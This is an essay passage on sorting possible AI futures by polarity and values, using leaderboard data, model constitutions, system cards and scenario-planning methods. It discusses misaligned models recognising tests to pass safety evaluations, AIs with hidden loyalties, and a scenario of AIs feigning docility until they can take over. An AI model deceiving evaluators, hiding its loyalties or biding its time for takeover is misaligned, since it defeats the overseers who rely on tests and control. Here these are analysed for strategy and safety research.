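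The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which overstates the competition because a company's new model can replace its own earlier one. OpenAI's o1-mini took the lead in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI's o1 replaced it and led for another 98. OpenAI therefore led for 194 consecutive days, about twice as long as either model did. Epoch AI also counts any increase in the score as a new lead, even when it is smaller than the uncertainty in the scores, and notes that a stricter rule would make several leads moderately longer.

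Still, the developers were close together in mid-2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, while models from Google and Meta scored about 155. Separately, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. In *Paul Kedrosky Presents Us with the ECI*, the economist DeLong concludes that the market is no longer winner-take-all, provided that the index is the right measure and the top model's edge has in fact shrunk from 26% to 6%.

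A market can have no single winner without the world being multipolar. The index covers released models, so it would miss a developer that kept its best model secret, as Tegmark's Omega Team did. Several companies may also amount to one power if their government can take them over. And a lead matters more the faster AI improves, as with the 13-week lead in the earlier example. A seven-week lead makes the leader about 1.2 times as capable as its rival if abilities double every six months, but about 11 times as capable if they double every two weeks.

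The most direct evidence about values comes from what developers publish about their models. A model's constitution sets out how its developer wants it to behave and whose instructions should take priority. A system card helps show whether training worked by reporting the model's test results, which may include tests for deception and other signs of misalignment.

An AI's constitution gives limited information about who will be in charge later. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill considers a company or country that builds a superintelligence. He thinks the obvious arrangement would let the project's governing board change the constitution and have the final say wherever it is unclear. The board's aims could then matter more than the published text. He also warns that an AI might have a secret loyalty that nobody can detect, in which case its real principal wouldn't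 appear in the constitution.

A system card is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned model can recognise a test. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being aligned, and an aligned model has a 99% chance of passing. If a misaligned model has only a 10% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability of alignment to 91%. If a misaligned model usually realises it is being tested and has a 90% chance of passing, a pass raises the probability only to 52%. The second case becomes more plausible as models become more capable.

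Present evidence is therefore better on polarity than on values, mostly because models' rankings are easier to measure than their motives. We can infer little about a lasting order from either kind of evidence. In Aaronson and Barak's Paperclipalypse, AIs pretend to be docile tools, like those in Futurama, until they are ready to strike, so a world heading for extinction could look for years like one of the better worlds. Deception could also distort a count of powers. If AIs in ten rival ministries and companies were secretly loyal to one person, the world would look multipolar until that person gave them an order.

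Waiting might not help either. *Ranking the endgames of AI development* suggests that widespread misinformation would probably make it hard for people living after an AI takeover to tell a beneficial takeover from a tyranny or something worse.

### What people could do with the answer

MacAskill's essay for Forethought lists actions that might improve the long-run future, though he warns that he hasn't examined them deeply and that many may turn out to be misguided or harmful. Some would change what AIs want. He distinguishes value-alignment, in which the AI wants to do good, from corrigibility, in which it lets some humans correct it, and from control, in which it couldn't do harm even if it tried. All three can help prevent an AI takeover, but he sees two further reasons to work on value-alignment. Leaders who rely on AI advisers may make better decisions if those advisers push back against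 selfish plans. If an AI with some concern for people does take over, it might leave them a flourishing society on Earth.

Other actions change who gets to choose the AI's values. Most democracies use plurality voting, in which each voter names a single candidate. MacAskill argues that this represents people's wishes very poorly. He prefers approval voting, in which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable, or deliberation among randomly chosen citizens. If many people decide together what a superintelligence should do, the voting rule could affect the result for a very long time.

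The list also includes ways to limit concentrated power. Governments could require AIs to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and could buy military AI from more than one provider. Countries other than the leader could strengthen their position in the chip industry. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan already have essential or nearly essential roles in it, which would give them bargaining power early in an intelligence explosion. The Dutch government, for example, has some influence over who receives the machines that make advanced chips, though it may have little over the goals of an American company's AI.

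Limiting concentrated power is mainly about how many people the AI answers to, so it belongs to the values question, even though it can seem like the natural policy for someone who puts polarity first. MacAskill thinks a project that controls superintelligence might gradually turn into something like a world government. Partly for this reason, he would rather several countries build superintelligence together than one country or company build it alone, unless that country distributes power widely. If the joint project did become a world government, it would be a singleton that answers to many countries. A world where three dictators each had a superintelligence would be multipolar, but far fewer people would have a say.

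The number of powers does matter for decisions about speed. A country with a long lead can slow down during an intelligence explosion without a rival overtaking it, and so have more time to work on alignment. But the same lead could leave a single extremely powerful organisation in charge, so someone who considered only alignment might welcome a lead that someone who considered only polarity might oppose. Designing a plan that tries to get the benefit without the danger requires asking both questions. MacAskill prefers plans of this kind, such as spreading power across several companies within the leading country or having a coalition of democracies lead together.

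Corrigibility raises a similar difficulty within the values question. An AI that its controllers can correct is safer if its values are wrong, but more dangerous if the controllers are planning a coup. Whether to make an AI more corrigible therefore depends on both who controls it and how likely it is to be misaligned.

Aaronson and Barak give a reason not to start with the choice between Singularia and Paperclipalypse, which could be a poor guide to policy even if the most value depends on it. They think rules would hardly matter in AI-Fizzle and would be superfluous on the way to Singularia. On the way to Paperclipalypse, anything short of a worldwide, militarily enforced shutdown might delay the end by only a few years. They suggest that one might concentrate on the other scenarios, however likely Paperclipalypse is, because more can be done about them.

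That argument applies to laws but not to research. If technical work can change whether an AI is aligned, a delay of a few years could be extremely valuable to the people doing it. A commenter called Matt observed that one camp in AI alignment is concerned with Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and the other with Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, and wasn't surprised that they agree on nothing. They may disagree partly because each camp sorts futures by the difference it hopes to influence.

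### Whether a scheme needs a first question

Scenario planners in business and government often start with two questions instead of choosing one. Futuribles' *Scenario Building* describes the two-by-two technique, in which a group uses the two most important and most uncertain drivers of change as the axes of a grid. Planners add other drivers later, when they write a story for each cell, as in the United Nations Development Programme's guide to the method.

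Neither question comes first in the earlier grid of polarity and alignment. The axes of such a grid have to be uncertain as well as important, so planners who were almost sure that developers would solve alignment might replace that axis with the choice of principal. The grid would then be more informative about the futures they expected, but it would leave out the future in which everyone dies.

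The guidance quoted by Nova warns against scenarios that fall neatly into good and bad worlds. In the grid of polarity and alignment, both misaligned cells are bad for people, so a planner may learn little from them except to avoid misalignment. A grid of polarity against the breadth of the principal would have more mixed outcomes. One power might serve everyone but make a mistake that nobody can correct, and several powers might each serve a small elite but let people move between them.

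Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) observe in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method* that researchers have called the 2×2 method the standard approach to scenario planning. Yet planners interpret it in two distinct ways, even within the same school, and each interpretation has advantages and drawbacks. Two groups could therefore agree on the axes for a grid of AI futures and still disagree about how to use it.

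Planners can also use more than two questions. According to *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of the field's techniques, planners can generate the basic logic of a scenario by many methods. Roth et al. (2024) use "n-factorial" scenarios, which allow more than two factors. Morphological analysis, which Özcan and colleagues used for their five AI scenarios, also allows more than two.

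A small example shows how this could work for the futures after superintelligence. Suppose there are three uncertainties:

- **Whom the most powerful AIs serve:** nobody, a small group, one state, several rivals or all of humanity.
- **How many powers there are:** one, a few or many.
- **Whether people can still change the arrangement:** yes or no.

These give 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 combinations, but some are contradictory. If all the most powerful AIs serve one small group, that group is the only top power, so it can't be one of a few or one of many. The same is true of a single state. This removes eight combinations. It is also contradictory for a single power's AIs to serve several rivals, because rivals who controlled that power together would have become a joint principal. That removes two more and leaves 20.

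The method did not require any of the three uncertainties to come first. It also makes the dependence between polarity and values explicit, because every combination removed was an impossible pairing of the two. A tree that started with either one would spread this information over several branches, where it would be easier to miss.

Few people can think carefully about 20 futures at once, so someone has to choose a handful to describe or arrange them into groups, and that choice gives some questions priority again. A planner who picked five combinations, each with a different answer about whom the AIs serve, would in effect have put that question first.

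Some questions also need to come early because others make no sense without them. It makes no sense to ask whom an AI serves in a world without AI, or how many powers there are once nobody is left to hold power. *60+ Possible Futures* starts with whether AGI exists and, if it does, whether people survive, so neither the number of powers nor their values come first. As a result, its last group includes both a world that the US government rules with an aligned AGI and one where many AGIs compete and only some care about people.

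In other cases, the best order for the questions may depend on who is using the scheme. In the guidance Nova quotes, planners start with a particular issue or decision, then consider the driving forces and uncertainties. A developer deciding whether to release a model mainly needs to know whether it is aligned. A diplomat negotiating a joint AI project already assumes there will be one project and needs to settle whom it will serve. An official deciding whether to let one company buy its last serious rival could reasonably start with how many powers there will be.
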